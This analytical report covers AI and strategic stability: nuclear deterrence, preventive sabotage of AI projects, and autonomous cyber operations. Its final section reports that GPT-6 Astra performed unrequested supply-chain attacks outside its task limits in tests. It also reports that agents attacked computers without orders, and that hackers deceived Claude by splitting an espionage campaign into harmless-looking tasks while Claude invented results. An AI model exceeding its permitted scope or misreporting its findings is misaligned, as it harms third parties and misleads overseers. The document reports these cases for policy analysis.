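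Dispersal makes a nuclear arsenal harder to destroy because an attacker would have to succeed against submarines, lorries, aircraft and buried stores at nearly the same moment. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, they could move to waters that enemy forces can't enter. Fearon passes on a suggestion from his colleague Andrew Lim that the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Russia in Lake Baikal and China in Lake Qinghai.

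**Decoys.** Dummy launchers force the attacker either to identify the real ones or to hit everything. If a country has 100 launchers and 900 convincing dummies, the attacker faces 1,000 targets. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argued in a 2023 book that no computer, however powerful, may be able to combine data from many sensors well enough to find every weapon. AI would also help the defender design better decoys. The argument is weaker if a small detail distinguishes all the dummies from real launchers.

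Some hypersonic missiles can change course at random in flight. A defence can't predict their path, and every additional missile or decoy makes its task harder. If a country feared that an AI might hijack its communications with missiles in flight, it could load their instructions before launch, using isolated equipment, and not contact them again. Fearon admits that this would be dangerous.

**Other means of delivery.** Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear weapon delivered some other way. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon thinks a desperate state might also hide weapons on the seabed, in space or inside its enemy's territory. Pimpale is more doubtful about Poseidon, because it can attack only coastal targets and a country able to find submarines could probably find a torpedo too.

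Fearon's most convincing argument, however, is that leaders would struggle to be confident that a disarming strike would work. It would require thousands of pieces of equipment to work as intended on one day, and nobody could rehearse it against the real enemy. If an AI's simulations gave the plan a 98% chance of success, a cautious leader would have no good way to check the figure.

The countermeasures take time, money and political will. Fearon recognises that AI could make a first strike more promising against a country that did not adapt its forces, and that how fast a country adapted would depend on politics and organisation. He and Pimpale disagree mainly about that speed. Fearon expects the defender to adapt in time because hiding weapons is easier than finding them, whereas Pimpale thinks AI could let the attacker move first and keep moving faster than the defender.

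Some planners want to prepare before anyone knows whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. They model this on Cold War measures that made a first strike less attractive to either superpower.

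### An illustration with 600 weapons

A hypothetical example shows how reliable a first strike would have to be. Suppose a country keeps 600 nuclear weapons in 600 separate places, and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, six weapons would survive. The chance that none would survive is 0.99^600, or about 0.24%.

If the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each weapon, the chance that none survives is about 55%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker could have no more than about a 1 in 60,000 chance of missing each one.

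Missile defence has a large effect on these numbers. Suppose the strike is 99% effective against each weapon, and a shield then stops nine out of ten of the survivors. One weapon in 1,000 gets through on average, so the chance that none gets through is again about 55%, instead of 0.24%, which still leaves a chance of about 45% that at least one does.

All these results depend on independence, meaning that the loss of one weapon doesn't change the odds of losing another. But real weapons share submarines, bases, radio links and commanders. For example, if 12 missiles are on one submarine, sinking it destroys all 12.

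A shared command network matters even more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cyber attack disables the whole network, so that no weapon receives the order to launch. The chance of no retaliation then rises from 0.24% to just over 10%. Building another 600 weapons would not bring it below 10%, because the new weapons would depend on the same network. A country that feared such an attack would do better to spend its money on a second, separate way of sending the order.

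Fearon points out that damage to a command network would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before anyone restored contact. Several countries have also prepared for a loss of contact. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system in case its leaders lost contact with their forces.

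Shared failures can hurt the attacker too. Suppose one program identifies all the mobile launchers, and there is a 5% chance that a new kind of camouflage fools it everywhere. The attacker then can't be more than 95% sure of success, however accurate its missiles are.

### The Russian and Chinese arsenals

Russia has by far the larger arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists, which compiles the most widely used public estimates, put Russia's military stockpile at about 4,300 warheads in 2025. Roughly 1,700 were on long-range missiles or at bomber bases, and the rest were in storage or meant for shorter-range weapons. Outsiders now have less information because Russia stopped sharing data under New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

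China is catching up in nuclear weapons. In 2020 the Pentagon put its arsenal in the low 200s. The American Foreign Policy Council (2026) cites later Pentagon estimates of more than 600 operational weapons in 2024, over 1,000 in 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. The council believes these projections are too low, and quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of American nuclear forces, who said in 2025 that China's growth had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made".

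| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | About 4,300 in 2025 | More than 600 in 2024 |
| Expected size | No firm public projection | Over 1,000 in 2030 and 1,500 by 2035 |
| Land-based missiles | Silos and mobile launchers | Silos, including some 300 new ones, and mobile launchers |
| Missile submarines | About a dozen, patrolling mostly in defended waters near home | Six, patrolling mostly in defended waters near home |
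| Mobile launchers in peacetime | In garrison | In garrison |
| Early warning | Six of ten planned satellites and a complete ring of radars | A newer network of satellites and large radars |

*To Deter and Assure*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research group, predicts that China will soon join Russia as a nuclear peer of the United States. That is an exaggeration if it refers to total stockpiles, since 1,500 Chinese warheads would be about a third of Russia's present number. It is more reasonable if it refers to weapons ready for long-range use, since 1,500 would be close to Russia's 1,700.

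For an attacker, the number of places to hit matters more than the number of warheads. Russia has only a little over 300 land-based long-range missiles, many of which carry several warheads, and it keeps just a few submarines at sea at any time. An attacker trying to disarm Russia would therefore have to find far fewer targets than its 4,300 warheads. This would still be much harder than disarming China, which has fewer and noisier submarines.

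China's submarines stay close to home, so American forces hunting them would know roughly where to look. But those forces would have to operate among Chinese ships and aircraft that are there to drive them away. China's new silos add hundreds of targets, and an attacker can't tell from a photograph which ones contain missiles. If the build-up continues, the United States would find it considerably harder to defeat China's deterrent after a breakthrough in 2035 than after the same breakthrough today.

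An attacker also has to consider other countries' nuclear weapons. If the United States disarmed China, Russia would still have its arsenal, and it would have good reason to fear that it was next. If China disarmed the United States, Britain and France would each still have nuclear submarines, though Pimpale considers it very uncertain whether they would retaliate for an ally.

### When a state fears that it can be disarmed

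Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike will remain too uncertain to attempt, AI could still make nuclear war more likely. Karl Mueller, who also wrote for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Fearon doubts that a government would launch a planned attack merely because its chances of success had improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

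A frightened government can raise its alert level by sending submarines to sea and launchers out of their garrisons. This makes the weapons harder to destroy, but it also looks much like preparation for an attack. The government can also plan to fire before enemy warheads land. Under its 2024 policy, Russia may use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information about a massive air or missile attack crossing its border. A Chinese military text, quoted by Pimpale, describes launching a retaliatory strike after confirming an enemy launch but before the warheads explode. With such plans, both countries would depend more heavily on warning systems like those that failed in 1979 and 1983.

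Delegating launch authority makes it less likely that an attack on a few leaders would prevent retaliation. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might do this if it feared assassination by AI-guided drones, because only its president can order a launch. They also imagine automatic systems that would fire unless someone cancelled the launch at regular intervals. Such systems would make it harder for governments that have promised human control over nuclear use to keep that promise.

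Giving more people the authority to launch also creates more chances for a mistake. If 30 commanders could each launch on their own, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the combined risk would be about 3% a year. A government might accept that risk if it thought it was about to lose its deterrent altogether.

Building more weapons gives rivals a reason to do the same, even though it may seem safer. National Defense University's *WMD* (2025) warns of a new arms race as the United States, Russia and China all modernise their forces while one of them seriously explores a defence against the others' missiles. The United States has been planning such a shield, called Golden Dome, since 2025. China has the same reason to fear it that the Soviet Union had to fear SDI, although the shield's supporters see it as protection from attack.

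Some Chinese missiles add a further risk. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that China is fielding regional missile systems that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. In a war over Taiwan, American forces might attack these missiles to protect their ships. If Chinese leaders already believed that American AI could find their nuclear forces, they might see the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm China.

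The United States would struggle to reassure China. It would have no way to prove that it could not find China's submarines, and if it could find them, it would want to keep that secret so that China did not move them.

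## Sabotage, preventive attack or waiting: the debate since 2025

An American president could promise never to use a superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, but nobody could hold the next president to that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It is the main theoretical reason to expect a state to attack a rival that has not yet harmed it.

### Why a promise is not enough

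James Fearon described the problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the source of the model Goldstein later applied to people and AI. A rising state would like to offer its rival a fair and lasting deal, but once stronger it will have reason to demand more. The weakening state may fight now, even if it expects no attack, because it fears the terms it would have to accept later. Before 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, pressed for an early war partly because he expected rearmament to make Russia too strong by about 1917.

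Fearon also pointed out that governments have reasons to misrepresent what they know. A company may exaggerate its progress towards superintelligence to attract investors, while its government may play that progress down to avoid provoking sabotage. A rival therefore can't rely on either account.

### A rumour in numbers

In a simple example of the decision, two equally strong states divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods, so each can expect 5 in total. One of them hears that the other is about to build a superintelligence. If it goes to war immediately, it has a 50% chance of winning and keeping the whole prize for all ten periods, but it loses c in the fighting whoever wins. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − c, or 5 − c.

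If the state waits and the rumour is false, it still gets 5. If the rumour is true, its share falls to 0.05 from the second period, so it gets 0.5 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.95, which is 4.05 less. If q is the probability that the rumour is true, waiting is worth 5 − 4.05q on average, and war is the better choice when c is below 4.05q.

With c = 1, the state attacks if q is above about 25%, so it would go to war over a report that was probably false. Nuclear weapons make c far larger. The state can lose at most 4.05 by waiting, so if it would lose more than that in a war, an attack isn't justified even if it knows the report is true. If the loss from an ordinary war is 1 and nuclear escalation would add another 100, even a 3.1% chance of escalation rules out the attack.

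The length of the rival's lead matters too. If spies or engineers closed the gap after three periods, the state would lose only 3 × 0.45, or 1.35. With c = 1, it would then need to be about 74% sure the rumour was true before attacking. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* offers a way to tell temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones, and warns that governments could overreact to the first or underestimate the second.

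Having time to check the rumour matters even more. Suppose the state could learn the truth during the first period and still fight on equal terms at the start of the second. If the rumour proved true, the state would fight then and get 0.5 + 4.5 − c, the same as if it had attacked at once. If the rumour proved false, it would have avoided a pointless war. An immediate attack makes sense only if leaders think they will lose their chance to fight before the evidence arrives, and an intelligence explosion might lead them to think so.

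Some of the example's assumptions are clearly unrealistic, such as that a state could take everything from a nuclear power by defeating it. A worried state might not need to defeat its rival, since it could gain time by damaging the rival's project. Each period of delay is worth 0.45 if the rumour is true. With q at 50%, sabotage that gained two periods would be worth 0.45 on average, so an operation with small enough drawbacks could be worthwhile when a war would not be.

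The prize in the example also stays the same size. If superintelligence made the world ten times richer, 5% of the new total would equal half of the old one, though this would do little to reassure a government that feared for its survival. The example leaves out the rival's response, which might be to hide its project, make an offer or strike first. It also excludes the possibility that the superintelligence escapes control, in which case both sides could lose everything.

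### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues based their 2025 MAIM proposal on sabotage. They argue that a rival that controlled a superintelligence could overwhelm everyone else, as the Spanish conquerors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and that a superintelligence the rival failed to control would also threaten other states' survival. They conclude that no great power would accept either prospect, and that each would disable a threatening project before it succeeded.

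They also think AI projects are easy to damage. Companies train leading models in huge data centres full of expensive chips, and some of these centres use as much electricity as a city. A worried state would start with espionage, to learn how advanced the project was. Its hackers or agents inside the company could then secretly sabotage the model's training, perhaps in ways the engineers would blame on their own mistakes. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and after that it could bomb them. Because every power could do this to the others, none would dare to bid openly for a monopoly.

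The proposal includes ways to keep this stand-off from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other in advance which steps they might take. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of the work inside to know that nobody was racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues would combine this deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to keep their own country competitive.

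"Superintelligence Strategy" offered mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, as a description of the present as well as advice. It claimed that the great powers were already approaching such a stand-off, but the evidence for this is thin. Chinese companies have copied American models, which is not sabotage. Chinese hackers have gained access to American infrastructure, but they seem to have been preparing for a war over Taiwan. China and Russia have so far had to react only to models well short of superintelligence, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026.

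MAIM also resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made a first strike pointless. Under MAIM, peace would rest on a constant readiness to strike first.

### Red lines, spies and targets

Mazarr had already criticised the proposal with two other RAND researchers in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which examined both MAIM and the policies around it. Around the same time, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan needed changes before it could meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticised the plan more bluntly in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

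Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later took a more favourable view. His *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) collects the best arguments on both sides. He mostly discusses a China that wants to stop an American project, but says the same reasoning would apply with the countries reversed.

One problem is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas a laboratory improves its models gradually. Even the start of an intelligence explosion would be hard to date, and the United States could add computing power so slowly that no single step gave China a reason to act. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would shoot.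 This is reasonable, but vague limits also encourage rivals to test them. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down.

Delaney adds that a state could make its limits clear by starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate before escalating. This would work better if progress took years than if a lead could become decisive within months.

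A state would also need to know what its rival was doing. Rehman and colleagues doubt that any government could learn enough about a foreign AI project to justify starting a war. Delaney is more confident in China's spies, since American companies probably can't keep them out, and he expects an intelligence explosion to last long enough for China to notice it. But he concedes that predicting a new technology's effects is far harder than following its development. Chinese intelligence could have an accurate copy of a laboratory's test results and still not know whether the model could find a submarine. Many influential people in China also doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence, so China might ignore the warning signs if they are wrong.

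Even with good intelligence, there might be too many targets. Mazarr writes that without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland. Delaney replies that most computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places. Moving it underground, or training one model across many distant sites, would be slow and expensive, and the attacker might catch up in the meantime. Some sabotage wouldn't require destroying anything. If China claimed to have hidden malicious code in an American model, the United States might not dare to use that model for military planning, even if the claim was false.

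Bombing data centres also delays a country less if it is building new ones quickly. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and expects to add 100 this year and 200 next year. If an attack destroys 90 units at the start, the country ends the first year with 110 units instead of 200, and reaches 200 about five months late. Its government could shorten the delay by giving the surviving chips to its best laboratory. The attacker would have risked a major war to gain five months or less, unless it kept attacking or stopped the supply of new chips.

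The threat of sabotage might speed up the race. Mazarr argues that a country which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack. That would give each country a reason to work faster and in secret. Delaney thinks a government worried enough to sabotage an American project would probably also accept limits on its own, which would make it easier to agree on a joint slowdown. This is probably true of a government that fears losing control of AI, but one that fears only American domination would have less reason to stop its own project once the American one was destroyed.

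### Delaney's estimate of 25%

Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence. If China expects this, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that it will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If such attacks happen, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

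The claims don't need to be independent, because each probability assumes the earlier claims are true. But the result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If each estimate were ten percentage points higher, the product would be about 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that the whole dynamic slows AI development by six months or more. But by his definition, such a delay has already happened if the second claim is true, and the first two probabilities together give that a 42% chance. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then gives way. The 17-point difference is the chance that China does serious damage and the United States carries on anyway, which is probably the most dangerous outcome.

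He lists attacks from the mildest to the most dangerous: cyber attacks, unattributed sabotage (such as hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables), assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes and nuclear weapons. He thinks China is much less likely to use the more violent methods. Cyber attacks are already common between these countries, whereas bombing a civilian computer project in a nuclear-armed state would be unprecedented. So a six-month delay is more plausible if hackers alone could cause it, but no one has publicly shown that they could.

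Delaney treats whether states will behave this way and whether anyone should want them to as separate questions. The second depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and how much better or worse the world would be if China shared in running it. People who accept the same analysis but disagree on these points can want opposite policies. Someone who favours MAIM would leave American data centres somewhat exposed, in remote places and without the strongest computer security, so that China could watch them and if necessary disable them without killing many people. Someone who wants the United States to win the race would harden the data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

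### What leaders would have to believe

War is less likely than sabotage. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in which competition over AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability low in all three, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

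On that view, an American attack on a Chinese project that was catching up would be a greater risk than a Chinese attack on the leading American project. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might be able to use it to make an attack easier. It is somewhat reassuring that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, although some Americans urged it to.

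RAND republished the research as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the paper's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The numerical example above left out the last of these, because it assumed that the rival would certainly take 95% of the prize once it could. If there were only a 50% chance that the rival would abuse its power, a state facing a war cost of 1 would need to be about 49% sure of the rumour before attacking, rather than 25%. Chinese leaders who expected an American superintelligence to leave them alone would have little reason to attack, even if they were sure it existed.

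RAND found the danger greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the lead to last. A government that regards AI as another useful technology, like electricity or the internet, will assume that it has time to catch up. Clark concludes that explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack, but that leaving them ignorant hardly seems better.

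*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who believed that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. The advice also depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. As in other wargames, the participants risked nothing and may have been bolder than real officials. It is still worrying that a disagreement about a definition could affect whether a government thinks it has time to deliberate.

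Uncertainty about AI can either increase or reduce the pressure to attack, according to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language summary of another RAND study. A leader who isn't sure how far a rival has got may attack before it is too late, or may refuse to risk a war over a breakthrough that might not exist.

In the collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that faster development could make relations more stable by shortening the period in which nobody knows who is ahead. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks unrestrained competition makes disaster more likely. Kreps's argument works best if the truth is reassuring. In the numerical example, learning that the rumour is false removes the reason for war, but learning that it is true raises the largest loss worth accepting for an attack to 4.05. Faster development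 would also leave less time to find out whether the rumour is true.

### Doubts about a preventive war, and Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also doubt that states would go to war over AI. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyber sabotage might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looked harmless. American leaders decided against attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964, even though they had much better evidence of the threat and China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

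This scepticism has a drawback, because leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously may also fail to guard against losing control of it. The scepticism could also disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that in the Cuban missile crisis the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than let the balance of power move against it. They think a state might accept such a risk again, especially if it had clear evidence that its rival's AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion.

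They name other things that could make war more likely. Because AI is harder to count than missiles and tests of it are often wrong, two governments could each conclude that they would win a war. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had broken into its computers and left it less able to fight than it believed.

American politicians have done little to calm such fears. Rendall and colleagues note that a congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official could cite both as evidence that Washington would use a superintelligence to dominate other countries. Even so, Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race, and Mazarr finds that most reports on Chinese thinking agree. According to those reports, Chinese experts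 expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

Taiwan is the most likely place for these fears to lead to fighting. Its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China already claims the island. An attack there could slow an AI project more than an attack on data centres. For example, a country that has 100 units of computing power and expects 400 in two years would still have 100 if it received no new chips. China would suffer too, because it also uses Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The United States would keep the chips it had already installed, so a blockade would be most effective years before a breakthrough, when China would have the least evidence that one was coming.

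A war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI and then spread to AI facilities. Delaney observes that if China and the United States were already fighting, a further attack on data centres in the United States would seem less extraordinary. American leaders might think the same about attacking laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou.

### Whether restraint could last

If threats of sabotage are dangerous, the two governments could instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr proposes this as part of a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States would also watch foreign AI closely, keep up its own research so that it never fell far behind, and protect its society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He emphasises protection most. Dispersed data centres, better computer security and spare equipment would make an attack less useful,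 so neither side would have to rely on the other's promise. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want the United States to prepare for several possible futures without trying to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no country will suddenly gain a complete advantage. If he is right, the more urgent dangers are accidents and misuse, such as new diseases or agents that attack computers without orders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If progress is faster than he assumes, his strategy would still give data centres and power grids some protection, but promises of restraint would do little for a country that had just fallen far behind.

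Delaney suggests a more unusual promise. The United States could give its AI models governing instructions that forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to prevent anyone from building a model without this rule. In theory, this would solve the commitment problem, because the superintelligence would enforce the promise. But China would have to verify that the rule was in the model, that it worked, and that no secret copy existed without it. Delaney also doubts that Washington would agree to this.

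In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that both countries have misjudged their strategic situation. A race to superintelligence is attractive if superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, but they argue that this same belief makes the race self-defeating, because it invites attack from rivals and encourages each side to build something it may not be able to control. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other would too.

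The payoffs differ from those of an ordinary race. Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. A country then does better by holding back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American and Chinese decisions in more detail, as a series of interactions, and looks for conditions under which the two would cooperate.

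Whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5 depends largely on whether the winner could control its superintelligence. A government convinced that it could would see little reason to hold back. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strongest for leaders who worry about losing control of a superintelligence as well as about each other. Inspections could make each side more confident that the other was holding back, but AI projects are still harder to inspect than missile silos.

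### Seven responses, and how Russia differs from China

A state that heard of a rival's breakthrough could do nothing, but it could also steal the model, copy its methods, harden its own forces and networks, sabotage the project, bargain, threaten, or strike. It could do several of these at once. The table shows how each might suit China and Russia.

| Response | What it might achieve | Main weakness | China | Russia |
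|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | Gives the state the rival's model almost at once | The model soon goes out of date | Skilled spies, but too few advanced chips | Skilled spies and hardly any advanced chips |
| Copy | Produces a domestic model that engineers can improve | May be too slow | Several strong AI companies | Would need Chinese help |
| Harden | Makes retaliation more certain and hacking more difficult | Can look like preparation for war | Arsenal growing quickly | Large arsenal already in place |
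| Sabotage | Delays the rival, perhaps secretly | Discovery and retaliation | Its own AI projects are exposed to a similar attack | Few AI projects to lose |
| Bargain | Limits the project or gains a share of the benefits | Hard to verify or enforce | Can offer to limit its own AI | Can offer mainly nuclear and cyber restraint |
| Threaten | Stops the rival without fighting | The rival may think it is a bluff | Pressure on Taiwan and on trade | Nuclear threats |
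| Strike | Destroys data centres or chip factories | Risk of nuclear war | Chip factories in Taiwan are close | Few targets nearby, apart from undersea cables |

China would probably start with theft and copying, and Delaney thinks China's confidence that it can catch up is one of the strongest arguments against a Chinese attack. If China could stay only a few months behind, it might never face the sudden loss of power that makes preventive war tempting. Its shortage of chips weakens this argument, because a stolen model running on a tenth of the computers would do far less research.

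China might struggle to make its threats credible. According to Delaney, it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, and American leaders might wrongly assume that the next one is also a bluff. Minor sabotage would show that China was serious, but could also provoke the retaliation it hoped to avoid.

Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack a leading AI project, because it can't expect to catch up. Russia also has few advanced data centres, so an American attack on them in return would do it little harm. Washington would have to retaliate against something else, such as Russia's power grid or banks, and that would be more likely to lead to a wider conflict.

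But a delay alone would help Russia less than China. If Russian hackers stopped the leading American project for a year, Chinese companies would benefit most, and a Chinese superintelligence could leave Russia even more dependent on China. Russia's nuclear arsenal protects it better than a few months' delay would, so sabotage would probably only be an inexpensive supplement to nuclear threats and a hardened arsenal.

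Having two possible attackers makes every incident harder to interpret. If a training run at an American laboratory failed in suspicious circumstances, investigators might need weeks to determine whether Russia, China or faulty software was responsible. If Russia wanted to weaken both of its stronger rivals in the AI race, it could leave evidence that pointed to China.

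## Autonomous cyber operations, 2016 to 2026

AI agents can now do part of the hacking that a state would need to sabotage a rival's AI project. The evidence comes from tests on practice networks, real break-ins, and accidents in which agents attacked computers nobody had told them to attack. Tests can measure a model's ability, but only a real break-in shows whether hackers can use it against people trying to stop them.

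### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

On 4 August 2016, seven computers competed in a Las Vegas hotel for a first prize of $2 million. DARPA, which had also run the Strategic Computing programme, organised the contest and called it the Cyber Grand Challenge. Each computer received unfamiliar software and had to find the flaws, repair its own copy and exploit the same flaws in its opponents' copies, without help from its makers. The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University.

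The contest was much easier than real hacking. DARPA had written a simple operating system for it, with seven basic functions where an ordinary system has hundreds. Mayhem played against human teams at the DEF CON hacker convention later that week and finished last. It was a specialised program for finding and fixing flaws, so unlike a language model, it could not have read a company's emails or worked out which of its servers mattered.

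To repair a program during the contest, a computer had to take it out of service for a round, which lost points. The computer therefore had to judge whether the repair was worth making, a choice that companies and armies also face.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model can complete. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the tasks would become nearly three times as long at the first rate and nearly six times as long at the second. In May the institute reported that the newest models were above even the faster trend.

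The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are closed practice networks. One simulates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, some of the improvement could be luck.

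The range had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose a defender has a 5% chance of noticing each step and stops the attack whenever that happens. The attacker then has a 19% chance of completing all 32 steps unnoticed, and a model that succeeds 60% of the time on the undefended range would succeed about 12% of the time. If the chance of detection were 1% per step, it would succeed about 43% of the time. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about attacks on poorly monitored networks than about attacks on well-defended ones. Designers also build a way through into every range.

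### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability on a scale whose top level is Critical. Under the 2025 version of its rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the level below. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began to release a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers was to have access to the model's full abilities.

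This was OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and a company may benefit from having its model thought dangerous. The UK institute published a less flattering result on 28 September, after testing an early version of Astra in simulations with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the limits of its task, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a company whose software or services they use, as NotPetya did.

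A government would have to worry about this tendency as much as about the model's skill. An officer who told an agent to attack one air-defence network might find that the agent had also broken into a civilian company in a neutral country.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) was the first detailed account of hackers handing most of a real campaign to AI. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed that a group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computers. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

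The hackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and divided it into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated from the volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The hackers chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. Their share of the work was small, but it included most of the decisions that could have caused a diplomatic incident.

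In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. If an operator spends ten minutes on every four hours of Claude's work, one person could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once. Neslony hoped for this kind of reduction in human work when he described how few experts US Cyber Command has.

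Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries. The hackers had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved.

Outsiders had good reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's account. The company named no victims, published no technical traces that other researchers could have looked for, and did not explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state. It also corrected its first announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that freely available models would be regulated out of existence.

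Only Anthropic could see the hackers' conversations with Claude, so its description of how the hackers worked deserves more weight than its attribution of the campaign to China. Other companies have since described campaigns with a similar division of work, which makes Anthropic's account more believable, though those descriptions can't confirm who was behind GTG-1002.

### Chinese groups and a shared tool in 2026

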